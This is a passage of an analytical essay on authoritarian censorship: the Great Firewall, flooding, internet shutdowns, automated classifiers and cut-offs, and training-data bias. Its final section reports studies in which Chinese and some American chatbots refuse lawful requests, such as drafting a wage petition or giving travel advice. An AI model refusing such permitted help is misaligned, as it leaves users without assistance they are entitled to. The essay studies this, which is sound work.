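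Fear is the threat of punishment for speaking. Roberts finds that the Chinese state mainly uses it against journalists, activists, academics and people with large online followings. Punishment has become more common under Xi Jinping, but ordinary users still rarely face it. Threatening everyone would take a lot of resources and reveal that there was something to hide. In surveys, many Chinese people who had had a post removed said the removal made them angry rather than afraid.

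Flooding means producing distracting or favourable material to drown out what the ruler dislikes. China's best-known example is the "50 cent party", the nickname for people who post on the government's behalf while posing as ordinary citizens. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analyses leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. The emails contained 43,757 fabricated posts. Most were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary heroes, and almost none were arguments with anybody, although journalists and scholars had generally assumed that the 50 cent party argued with critics. The posts came in coordinated bursts, often around protests or just before dates when the government might expect trouble.

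The researchers estimated that the government fabricated 448 million posts in 2013. They reached this figure by scaling up from the one district:

| Area | How they obtained the number | Posts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhanggong, leaked emails | Direct count | 30,215 |
| Zhanggong, total | The emails covered 202 of 1,031 known accounts of the relevant type | 154,216 |
| Jiangxi province | Same number of posts per internet user as Zhanggong | 10.65 million |
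| China | Same number of posts per internet user as Jiangxi | 448 million |

If Zhanggong's propaganda office was twice as busy as a typical one, the national figure is double the true one. King and colleagues state these assumptions and invite others to change them. However, their figure of about 1 fabricated post in every 178 on commercial social media looks wrong. Dividing 80 billion commercial posts by all 448 million fabricated ones gives that figure, but by their own account more than half of the fabricated posts appeared on government sites. Dividing by the 212 million on commercial sites gives about 1 in 380.

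The researchers also could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone. Local officials may have been meeting a quota with the safest material they could think of, although the timing of the bursts suggests that someone had a purpose.

Friction makes information slow, expensive or tiresome to reach. The standard example is China's Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites. Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through a computer abroad, can get around it. Yet Roberts cites surveys in which only about 3 to 5 per cent of urban residents used one. Among internet users who knew they could get past the firewall but didn't, most said they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too much bother, and very few mentioned fear.

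Friction works well because most people are not looking for anything in particular. Suppose a factory fire kills thirty people, and censors delete most reports of it. A victim's relative will spend an evening searching. Someone who would have read about the fire only if it appeared on her screen will read something else and not notice anything missing. Roberts found that only half of the Chinese internet users in an urban survey knew the firewall existed. Users who ran into a block could easily mistake it for a technical fault.

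A barrier like this lets some people through, and Roberts argues in her book *Censored* that this serves the government better than a perfect barrier would. People who badly want foreign information can get it without having to fight for it. They tend to be younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics than average, so they would be effective opponents if the state gave them a reason to oppose it. Similarly, the censor in the previous section's toy model gained little by hiding more than half of all protest.

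Governments can also make information harder to reach beyond their own borders. Tech Policy Press's *How Cyberattacks Became a Censorship Tool* describes attacks that overwhelm Venezuelan news sites with traffic until the pages stop loading. The attackers are hard to identify, and most readers give up without asking what went wrong.

### When people do not want what the censor hides

Low VPN use could mean that people want foreign news but find the tools too troublesome, or that they would not read it even if it were free. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang separated these explanations in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) by giving Beijing university students free access to the uncensored internet. The experiment had about 1,800 participants and followed them for 18 months.

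Free access alone changed very little, because the students who received it did not expect foreign news to be worth reading. Nearly half never used the access, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang also temporarily encouraged some students to read foreign news, partly by giving small rewards for quiz answers they could find there. The students had shown little interest in uncensored news mainly because they had never tried it, and they kept reading it after the encouragement ended. They learned about events that censors had hidden, became more sceptical of the government, and changed their stated plans.

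This is the best evidence that silence can sustain itself through lack of demand for uncensored information. People who have grown up with censored media may not look for anything else even when they can, so a ruler who keeps them from developing a taste for it can spend less on blocking access. Their silence is close to that of people who have nothing to say. Information also spread only weakly from the students who had it to their roommates, so a few well-informed people would not necessarily inform everyone else.

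But the same results should worry a ruler. A few months of modest encouragement had lasting effects, and a scandal or an economic crisis might prompt far more people to seek uncensored news than a quiz can. The experiment cannot show what would happen then. Students reported their intentions, but Chen and Yang did not observe them joining protests, and students at leading Beijing universities have more to lose from protesting than most people do.

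### The Instagram block of 2014

In September 2014, during pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which many people in China used every day to look at pictures of friends and pop stars. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that the block unintentionally led millions of people to acquire VPNs so that they could keep using Instagram. Once they had VPNs, they also joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. Many who had shown no interest in politics began to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia, follow Chinese activists, and discuss the protests in Hong Kong.

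Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people curious about it. Instagram became less popular in mainland China after the block, as the censors would have wanted, but the government was damaged by what people found while trying to keep using it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose getting a VPN takes a user 10 units of time and trouble. On the same scale, she values access to Facebook at 3 and to foreign news at 1, so she doesn't get one. Then the government blocks Instagram, which she values at 8. Access to all three is now worth 12 to her, so she gets the VPN. She can then read foreign news with almost no extra effort, though she would never have gotten a VPN for that alone. If the government had blocked Instagram before she started using it, she might have valued it at only 2. The total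 would have been 6, and she wouldn't have gotten the VPN.

The effect was large for the people it reached, but it did not defeat the firewall. Most Chinese internet users had never used Instagram, so blocking it did not interrupt a habit. In 2017, Roberts still described the firewall as largely effective. Still, each time a government blocks a popular service, more people get tools for evading censorship, and they keep those tools afterward.

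### Lies that viewers could check

Censorship can also fail when people discover that the state has lied to them. In the summer and autumn of 1989, East German state television played down or misrepresented the exodus through Hungary. In *Sometimes Less Is More* (2020), Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula compared weekly surveys of East German viewers' opinions of state television with West German news broadcasts from the same period. Viewers disapproved of the state's coverage when Western reports showed them that it was false.

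Western television had not always hurt the regime. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could receive it were more satisfied with life under communism than those who could not, probably because they watched it for entertainment. The two findings are compatible, because West German television entertained East Germans for years before the emigration crisis began and they could use it to catch their own government lying.

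Gläßel and Paula's surveys measured disapproval of a news programme, not whether people would join a protest. But they do suggest that a censor takes a particular risk in telling a specific lie about something people can check. Quietly deleting a post avoids that risk because it leaves no claim to refute.

### Turning off the internet

The bluntest method is to cut off everyone's communications. On 28 January 2011, three days after mass protests began against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government shut down almost all internet access and suspended mobile phone service. The protests grew, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

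Navid Hassanpour argued in *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) that Egypt's 2011 internet and phone shutdown helped the protesters. People who had been following events from home had to go outside to find out what was happening or look for relatives they could no longer phone. The shutdown also affected many people who had paid no attention to politics. And because protesters could not easily arrange to meet in Tahrir Square, they gathered in many parts of Cairo at once, which stretched the police.

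Organisers had already called for large demonstrations after midday prayers on Friday 28 January, which would have brought people out of mosques all over the city whether or not their phones worked. Governments also tend to turn off the internet when they are already losing control, so we should expect shutdowns and growing protests to occur together even if neither causes the other. Hassanpour's evidence makes it plausible that the shutdown backfired, but nobody can say how much smaller the crowds would have been without it.

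On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered a block on 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because the companies had not registered with the authorities. Young people were already angry about corruption and had been sharing videos of politicians' children on expensive holidays. On 8 September they marched in Kathmandu, and police killed at least 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night, but crowds set fire to parliament the next day, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

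Protests over Iran's collapsing currency began in late December 2025 and spread nationwide. On 8 January 2026 the government cut almost all internet access, and security forces killed protesters in huge numbers. The death toll is disputed, but even the government's count is many times higher than Nepal's. The protests subsided, and the government was still in power at the end of January.

One difference is how much each government cut off. Nepal blocked the services people used most, including those families used to call relatives working abroad, but left the internet running. People could still use a VPN or an app the ban did not cover, and news of the killings spread within hours. The ban therefore gave nearly everyone a grievance without stopping them from acting on it. Iran's blackout did much more to keep people in one city from learning what was happening in another, and it hid much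 of the killing as it happened.

But Egypt's shutdown was also close to total, and Mubarak still fell. The outcomes match the behaviour of the armed forces more closely. Egypt's army declined to crush the crowds for Mubarak and Nepal's did not save Oli, while Iran's security forces kept shooting. A blackout may make a massacre easier to carry out and harder to document, but it does not make soldiers willing to commit one. Three cases can't establish a rule, particularly as Nepal was an electoral democracy whose prime minister could resign without fearing that the whole political system would fall. But they make it hard to credit Iran's blackout alone with ending the protests.

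### When suppression held

Suppression has worked best when people hardly noticed it. *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), a review of research on how internet users react, identifies three things people need in order to resist: awareness that censorship is happening, a reason to seek out what is missing, and the means to get it. Chinese users who don't know about the firewall lack awareness, and the students who ignored free access lacked a reason to use it. The Instagram block made people aware of censorship and gave them a reason to get around it, and millions then found the means.

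*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a regime can spend resources to hide its repression. Activists decide whether to organise, the regime decides whether to give in or repress them, and the public then decides whether to protest, based partly on what it has seen. When concealment becomes easier, the regime represses more in total but less in the open, so it can appear to be softening while it gets harsher. The paper applies the model to Russia from 2020 to 2025 and estimates that visible repression rose while total repression stayed near its maximum throughout. The estimate depends on the model and on opinion surveys in a country where honest answers can be risky, but it is a good reason to distrust any count of visible repression. Joshi reports that the average score on one index of digital repression rose from 0.12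 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, but an index of this kind may miss the most effective censorship.

Gradual change helps censors because people do not form habits around things they have never had. China had domestic substitutes for many of the foreign services it blocked, so most users had little to miss. People may also get used to censorship itself. Zirui Yang proposes in *Censoring the Small Stuff* that when censors remove harmless material as well as political threats, people come to see deletion as routine and object to it less.

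This differs from the Instagram case, where blocking harmless pictures caused all the trouble, probably because people lost much more there. Readers hardly miss a deleted joke, and another one takes its place. Instagram users lost an entire service that they used every day and could not easily replace. A government can probably get away with a great many small deletions, as long as it does not disrupt people's habits.

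In a crisis, rulers cannot censor gradually. Roberts found that many more people in China turned to VPNs in the days after a huge explosion in the port city of Tianjin in 2015, when they urgently wanted information that the domestic media were not providing. In a 2020 talk reported in APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, she called this friction's "Achilles heel". A barrier that stops mildly curious people does much less to stop frightened ones, and a sudden crackdown shows them that there is something to find. In emergencies, rulers have often blocked whole services because their censors could not read millions of posts fast enough. A machine that could read them all would let a government remove the dangerous ones and leave the service running, so censorship in a crisis would look much more like censorship on an ordinary day.

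## How automated censorship works and what it gets wrong

To remove only the dangerous posts in a crisis, a machine has to identify them. China's censors dealt with a small crisis in September 2025, when an open microphone at a military parade in Beijing caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin chatting about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes what followed. Talk of "150 years old" rose sharply on Chinese platforms until the authorities suppressed it. One man sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The joke stayed on his computer, disappeared from his phone, and never reached the colleague. The same thing happened to another user who tried the same phrase.

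Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, so he is not a neutral observer. But the episode shows that automatic censorship can reach a joke in a private message without anyone having to report it.

### What happens to a message

Outsiders do not know exactly what WeChat's software did with the joke, but the usual stages of such a system are publicly known. The first stage, matching, takes the least computing power. The software compares the text with a list of banned words and phrases. It also reduces each picture to a short code, or fingerprint, which barely changes if someone crops or shrinks the picture, and compares that code with those of banned pictures. Matching is very fast, but it finds only what somebody has already put on a list. The joke was probably blocked at this stage, since repeating the phrase was enough to trigger the block again.

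A message that matches nothing on the lists can go on to a classifier, a program that estimates from past examples how likely the censor would be to remove it. One of the simplest kinds, logistic regression, gives every word a weight and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ + w₂ + ...))

Here b is a starting value, usually well below zero because most posts are harmless, and each w is the weight of a word in the post. Suppose b is −5, "square" has a weight of 2, "everyone" and "tonight" have weights of 1.5 each, and all other words have a weight of 0. "Everyone to the square tonight" then totals 0, which gives a score of 0.5. But "Tonight's dancing in the square is open to everyone" also scores 0.5. Groups of retired people dance in public squares all over China in the evenings, so this classifier would give many harmless posts the same score as a call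 to protest.

Newer classifiers take into account the words around each word. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) compared four logistic regression models with classifiers built on pre-trained language models. A version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, performed best on two measures. One of them, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen censored post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uncensored one. A high ROC-AUC means the classifier ranks posts well, but the censor still has to decide what score should get a post removed.

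A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can also work from written instructions. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that such a model might need only a few examples to identify political dissent, which would make targeted censorship cheaper. Someone in China seems to have been working on this. A security researcher known as NetAskari found a dataset of instructions for a censoring language model and shared a sample with TechCrunch, a technology news site, which reported the find in March 2025. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told TechCrunch that a model trained on these instructions would control information more efficiently and in finer detail than keyword filters and manual review. The leak does not establish that anyone used the model or that it worked well.

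Whatever produces the score, someone has to choose a cut-off, and many systems need two. A platform might remove everything above 0.9, publish everything below 0.3, and send the rest to human reviewers, whose decisions become new training examples for the classifier. But if reviewers see only the middle band, nobody corrects the removal of harmless posts that scored 0.95, and the classifier may go on making the same mistake for years.

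### What people still do

Law reports that on Chinese platforms AI does the first scan while people make the final judgement, particularly in ambiguous cases. He also summarises the research group InterSecLab's analysis of leaked material about the surveillance and censorship systems that China exports. In those systems, AI looks for unusual patterns in network traffic and flags suspicious users. Human analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity, and decide what to do about flagged users.

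Human censors have less to do than in 2013, when King, Pan and Roberts found that human readers still singled out posts about protest. But people still have to make the most politically important decisions, such as whether a joke about immortality now counts as an insult to the leader and where to set the cut-offs.

It is unclear whether automation has saved the Chinese state much money. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. The estimate is old, and because it covers public security in general, it is a poor guide to the cost of censorship. The political scientist Jennifer Pan raises another doubt in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*: the same models that help a government sort through text also help everybody produce more of it, and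 she does not know which effect is larger.

### The arithmetic of a cut-off

Suppose people publish a million posts on a platform in a day, and 100 of them call for action, such as a march. These numbers and the error rates below are hypothetical.

On a strict setting, the software detects 99 per cent of the calls to action and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless posts. It catches 99 of the 100 calls but also removes 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless posts, so only about one removed post in a hundred is a call to action. On a lenient setting, it detects 90 per cent of the calls and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of harmless posts. It misses ten calls but removes only about 100 harmless posts, so nearly half of the posts it removes are calls to action.

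Human reviewers can clear the harmless posts, but this takes labor. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each flagged post, the strict setting creates 84 hours of work and the lenient one about an hour and a half. A platform with 100 million posts a day would need more than 1,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts under the strict setting, and about 20 under the lenient one. Posts are also out of circulation while they wait for review, and that delay may be enough for the censor's purposes.

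Moving from the lenient setting to the strict one catches nine more calls and removes 9,899 more harmless posts. A ruler should prefer the strict setting only if one missed call harms him at least as much as 1,100 wrongful removals. A missed call probably does less harm than that on an ordinary day, because in the toy model of a censor with evenly spread thresholds, hiding protest beyond 90 per cent made almost no difference.

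Now suppose a crisis breaks out and 10,000 of the million posts call for action.

| Day and setting | Calls removed | Calls missed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, strict | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| Ordinary day, lenient | 90 | 10 | about 100 |
| Crisis, strict | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Crisis, lenient | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99 |

The strict setting now catches 900 more calls than the lenient one and removes 9,801 more harmless posts. It is worth using if a missed call does at least as much harm as 11 wrongful removals, down from 1,100. So a ruler who makes the filter strict when trouble starts and relaxes it afterwards may be weighing the two kinds of error correctly.

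The table leaves out how many people read each post. A post the censor misses hardly matters if twelve people read it, but could matter more than all the other missed posts together if twelve million do. Platforms can partly address this by checking posts again as they spread, so that expensive review is concentrated on the few that many people see.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that this choice of cut-off is a lasting weakness of automated repression, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A strict cut-off flags innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a lenient one leaves blind spots that opponents can exploit. The argument covers any system that labels people, behaviour or messages as risky, including predictive policing. They maintain that more data or better engineering will not remove the dilemma,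 because real threats are rare, citizens adapt to surveillance, and officials have reasons to manipulate the numbers.

They expect regimes to swing between the two errors, which they call "threshold whiplash". In their account of China, Beijing judges local officials on whether they prevent petitions and "mass incidents", so the officials target too many people. People respond by wearing masks, moving to private chats and using coded language. When the backlash gets bad enough, Beijing loosens the controls and tries to repair the damage with propaganda.

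Their evidence that China struggles over cut-offs comes partly from its rules on algorithms. Since March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required large platforms to register recommendation systems that could affect public opinion or "social mobilisation". Platforms must file details of each system and a self-assessment, and update the filing when the system changes. These rules show that the state wants to supervise the settings as well as the results, but they are weaker evidence of a struggle, since a confident government might want the same paperwork.

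Private companies do much of the censoring in China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firm risks punishment by the state if it leaves up forbidden material, while removing too much is often the safer mistake. The paper applies this argument to companies that build chatbots, but the argument comes from older legal literature on intermediaries and fits social media platforms at least as well. We should therefore expect filters to be stricter than the ruler would choose. If harmless posts keep disappearing, he may not know whether the cause is his own policy or an overcautious company.

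Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument depends on wrongful removals making people angry enough to matter. That is plausible for arrests, because an innocent prisoner's family will be angry. But people may get used to deleted posts, as *Censoring the Small Stuff* proposes. If so, the 9,999 wrongful removals might do the ruler very little harm, and he could leave the filter on its strict setting all the time. The dilemma is probably real for police but much milder for a filter that nobody notices.

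### The blank sheets of November 2022

The chief example in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* is the end of China's "zero covid" policy. For nearly three years, local officials had rigidly enforced lockdowns. On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, in China's far west, killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims or delayed the fire engines. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities over the next few days, and many protesters held up blank sheets of paper. On 7 December the government announced that it would greatly relax the controls.

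The blank sheets illustrate a false negative. A list of banned words has nothing to match on a sheet without words. A classifier trained on earlier protests would have had no basis for giving blank paper a high score, and banning all pictures of blank paper would have removed many harmless ones. Protesters could also rely on common knowledge of what they would have written, because the whole country had been living under the same lockdowns.

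But once censors understand what the blank sheets mean, they can quickly fingerprint the most popular photographs and block the phrases people use to describe them. A blank sheet can also express a grievance but not the time or place of a march, so protesters still have to communicate those in words that software can read.

Most coded speech has another drawback, one that mostly didn't affect the blank sheets. If an expression is obscure enough to confuse the censor, it will also confuse strangers, so the speaker loses much of the audience. If it becomes popular enough for strangers to understand, the censor's staff can understand it too. Codes are probably more useful to small groups who already know one another than to someone trying to reach a city.

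The rest of the episode fits the theory less well. On 7 December, Beijing relaxed a public health policy that officials, guards in protective suits and health apps had enforced. A classifier's cut-off doesn't explain the lockdowns, and abandoning them did not mean that censors had become more lenient towards talk of protest. The timing is also a problem, because the government had already announced a first, smaller relaxation on 11 November, two weeks before the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention the economic and administrative strain it was under. The protests may have sped up the decision, but we can't tell by how much.

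The censors failed, but police still detained some of the protesters in the weeks that followed. Showing threshold whiplash in censorship itself would require measuring deletion rates before, during and after a crisis, and finding that censors deleted less because wrongful removals had angered people. The zero-covid episode does show officials overdoing a policy until the central government reverses it, but that pattern is much older than AI.

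### Whether better software ends the trade-off

With a given classifier, the censor can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A better classifier can reduce both.

For example, suppose the scores of harmless posts follow a bell curve, and the scores of calls to action follow an identical curve centred four standard deviations higher. With the same million posts and 100 calls, a cut-off that wrongly removes about 100 harmless posts misses 39 calls. Lowering it until it misses only five calls means removing about 10,000 harmless posts. If a better classifier separates the curves by six standard deviations, the censor still has to choose a cut-off, but one that removes about 100 harmless posts now misses only one call.

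So the claim that better engineering cannot remove the dilemma is true only in the sense that some error will always remain. The argument matters politically only if the remaining error is large enough to threaten the regime, which depends on the software and on what people do about it.

Automated censorship will probably always make some errors, partly because a text may not reveal what its writer means. "See you all at the square at eight" could be about dancing or about a march, and even an extremely clever reader could not tell which from those words alone. Software can also consider who sent the message and what the recipients have been reading, but this turns censorship into surveillance and needs far more data about each person.

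Censors want to remove the posts that would set off a protest, but nobody can identify those posts beforehand. If a crowd's behaviour depends on small differences in its members' thresholds for joining in, as Granovetter's model suggests, the same complaint about a bus fare might do nothing one day and start a riot the next. Engineers can therefore train a classifier only on a substitute, such as the posts that human censors removed in the past. A classifier that imitated those censors perfectly would also repeat their errors of judgement.

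People also change what they write once they know what the software removes, so a classifier's score on old posts overstates how well it will do on new ones. This change can help the censor if people give up on speaking, but it can also leave him with very little to learn from.

### A censor that learns from censored speech

Suppose 1,000 people in a town are angry with the mayor. Of these, 900 keep quiet and the other 100 write that they are "a little disappointed". A classifier trained on these posts will treat "a little disappointed" as dissent. When the mayor's new bridge collapses and people write "resign" and "come to the town hall", the classifier may miss their posts because none of the posts it learned from used those words about the mayor.

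In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a summary of his research, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that more repression leaves less useful information in an AI's training data, which makes the AI perform worse. He calls this the authoritarian data problem. He tested the idea on Chinese censorship in a study that first circulated in 2023 as "The Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

Soon afterwards, the political scientist Henry Farrell explained the method in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a real political sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, by the writer Cory Doctorow on Pluralistic, adds that the posts came from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain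 posts about it. Yang could therefore treat them as fairly candid. He then examined what happened as people censored themselves or disguised their views, and AI had to learn from what was left.

The AI became less accurate as repression increased. Its accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people stop hiding what they think, according to the abstract of the 2023 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). In the toy model, a crisis was the worst time for a censor to fail.

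Adding more data of the same kind barely helped, because the data was biased rather than scarce. If people in the town never write "resign" in public, ten million more of their public posts won't contain it either.

The AI became significantly more accurate when Yang added posts from outside the firewall, by Chinese-language Twitter users who could write more freely. Accounts of the study differ on how much of the damage this repaired. Farrell emphasises the improvement, while Doctorow reports that the AI remained wildly inaccurate compared with the same model trained on the full, uncensored set. Law concludes from academic simulations that foreign data does not make up for the bias, and adds that Chinese users of Western platforms do not write the way people do on Weibo. These accounts are compatible if foreign data closed part of a wide gap. But none of them says how much of the gap remained,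 so they are a poor basis for predicting how often a real system would fail.

The experiment has two limitations. The posts from early 2020 were probably less candid than the design requires, because police in Wuhan had already reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January for warning colleagues about the virus in a group chat, and long-time Weibo users were still in the habit of being cautious. The scores also came from a company's own censorship software, so "accurate" here means agreeing with another machine censor, and the experiment would have missed any blind spots in that software. I still expect the direction of the result to hold, since it is hard to see how hiding the relevant examples could make a classifier better at finding them.

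### Models that have read the rest of the world

Yang's experiment predates the spread of current language models, which may avoid much of the problem because they are trained on text from all over the world. A model trained on accounts of strikes in Poland, riots in France and the arguments of Chinese exiles can recognize a call for a mayor's resignation even if people in the mayor's town are too frightened to write one. A censor can also give the model written rules, so it needs far fewer local examples.

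In effect, this is Yang's foreign data on a much larger scale. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) had already described how text from democracies gives repressive governments valuable material for their AI, while censorship and propaganda seep into the AI that democracies build. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) still doubted that different algorithms, more computing power or more data could solve the problem, but he expected text from countries without internet censorship to make censorship more efficient.

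Censorship also affects language tools trained on censored text. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared tools trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia that operates under censorship, with tools trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. These tools represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it. The two versions associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. Baidu Baike also had over 27 million entries by 2024, against about 1.3 million for the Chinese-language Wikipedia, so anyone who collects Chinese text in bulk will collect a lot that has passed censorship. Some of this text reaches Western systems. Fortune (2026) reports a study in the journal *Nature* in which several GPT and Claude models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates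 between 3 and nearly 10 per cent.

Propaganda in the training text could make a model's answers more favourable to the government when someone asks its opinion, but this may not matter much to a censor. To work as a filter, the model only has to recognise a complaint or a call to gather, which it can do even after training on many editorials praising the Party.

The most relevant recent test supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues examined ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community, whose models anyone can download. They mainly studied which requests chatbots refuse, but they also found that the models could tell political criticism from help with organising people, even though some refused both. Ordinary AI can therefore make a distinction that Chinese censors once needed human readers to make. The test can't show how often a model would get it wrong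 across millions of slangy, hurried posts from people who are trying not to be understood.

Margaret Roberts still took the crisis problem seriously when Truex interviewed her in 2026. She suggested that a government relying on its own AI might suffer if that AI handled politics badly. A model trained to avoid a subject may be bad at assessing what other people write about it. This would be a problem for a company with only one model, but a state could keep an unrestricted model for its censors and give the public a restricted one, as communist Czechoslovakia reserved its opinion bulletin for officials.

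Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle whether current models still have Yang's blind spot. Researchers could take a current model whose training ended before a crisis such as the one of November 2022, give it the written rules that censors had at the time, and run it on posts from the weeks before and during the protests. If the model missed far more posts during the protests, current models would still have the blind spot. If it did about equally well in both periods, the problem would be mostly limited to older software.

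Even if a language model failed at first, officials could correct it much faster than an older classifier, which needed many examples of a new symbol before it could recognise one. An official can tell a language model in one sentence to hold back pictures of people with blank paper, and it can apply the rule to every new post within minutes. The remaining delay is the time officials take to notice what is happening, agree on what it means and dare to report it. If each round of the toy model lasts an hour, they have about half a day before half the population has joined.

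## When AI assistants decline to help with politics

The censors described so far act on text that already exists, but an AI assistant can act before the text is written. For example, a factory worker who is owed three months' wages might ask an assistant to draft a petition and suggest how to collect signatures. The assistant declines and advises her to contact the labour bureau. She may write the petition herself, but if she gives up, there is no post to delete, and nobody else knows that she tried.

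A few people have usually read a post before it is deleted, and researchers can count deletions. Liu and colleagues point out that only the person who asked sees an AI assistant's refusal. They add that refusals extend control to drafting, translating and organising, which social media moderators never controlled. Refusals also give people little to rally around. The worker could post a screenshot of the assistant's apology, but an ordinary filter can delete it.

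Chinese law requires companies to build in such limits. Rules in force since August 2023 require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment before launch. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 services and 306 apps had completed compulsory registration by November 2025.

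### Questions about politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) is the most careful count of refused questions so far. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They generally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations.

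When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

The evidence of false answers is weaker. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses missed the key facts completely, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within that range at about 8 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. That could be the kind of error any chatbot makes about a person it has little text on.

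Companies may have adjusted their models to refuse, or the models may have been trained on Chinese text from which censors had removed these subjects. Pan and Xu tried to distinguish between these explanations by asking the same questions in English. If censored text were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should have behaved much like the American ones in English, since Chinese censors never reviewed most English text. The Chinese models refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

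In a second test, on the 30 least sensitive questions, the two groups of models differed much less, so the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more likely to refuse on every subject. But this test does not separate deliberate adjustment from the effect of censored training text, because censored text has gaps on the same sensitive subjects. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in a version released before the rules of August 2023. This hints that the rules had an effect, but ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its fewer refusals just as well.

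Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor but say they have not shown it to be the cause. Their software counted short replies containing phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals, so some of those replies may have come from models that lacked the information.

Users may not recognise a refusal as censorship, because they nearly always get some kind of reply. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it declined, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Most tourists would probably assume the refusal was a glitch.

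### Requests to organise

Liu and colleagues tested newer models and asked them for help instead of facts. Their main experiment used 216 requests, each from "an ordinary citizen", with nearly the same wording apart from three differences. The requests concerned Chinese, foreign or invented cities. They asked for help either with organising other people in something peaceful and lawful, such as a petition or a one-day strike, or with researching and writing something alone. They also either supported or opposed a government policy.

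Refusal rates depended most on the place a request was about. In English, the four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86 per cent of requests about China, 24 per cent of those about foreign countries and 28.5 per cent of those about invented places. After adjustment for the other factors, the gap between China and foreign countries was 62 percentage points. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the researchers substituted Chinese cities.

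Asking for help with organising raised refusals by 27 points, and opposing the government raised them by 15. The refusal rates for the four combinations, averaged over all the places, were as follows.

| Share of requests that the Chinese models refused | Writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models therefore refused to help citizens rally peacefully for the government more often than they refused to help a lone critic write against it. China's human censors had similarly deleted praise for the government that was connected with a crowd.

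The average combines very different results from individual companies. Asking for help with organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but lowered them by 2 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek refused 90 per cent of requests about China, so its refusals seem to have depended on the country and hardly at all on the activity.

American models showed the same pattern more weakly. They refused 23 per cent of requests about China and almost none of the others, and they refused 15 per cent of requests to organise but under 1 per cent of requests to write alone. Chinese regulation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. General caution about sensitive subjects may produce part of it in both Chinese and American models.

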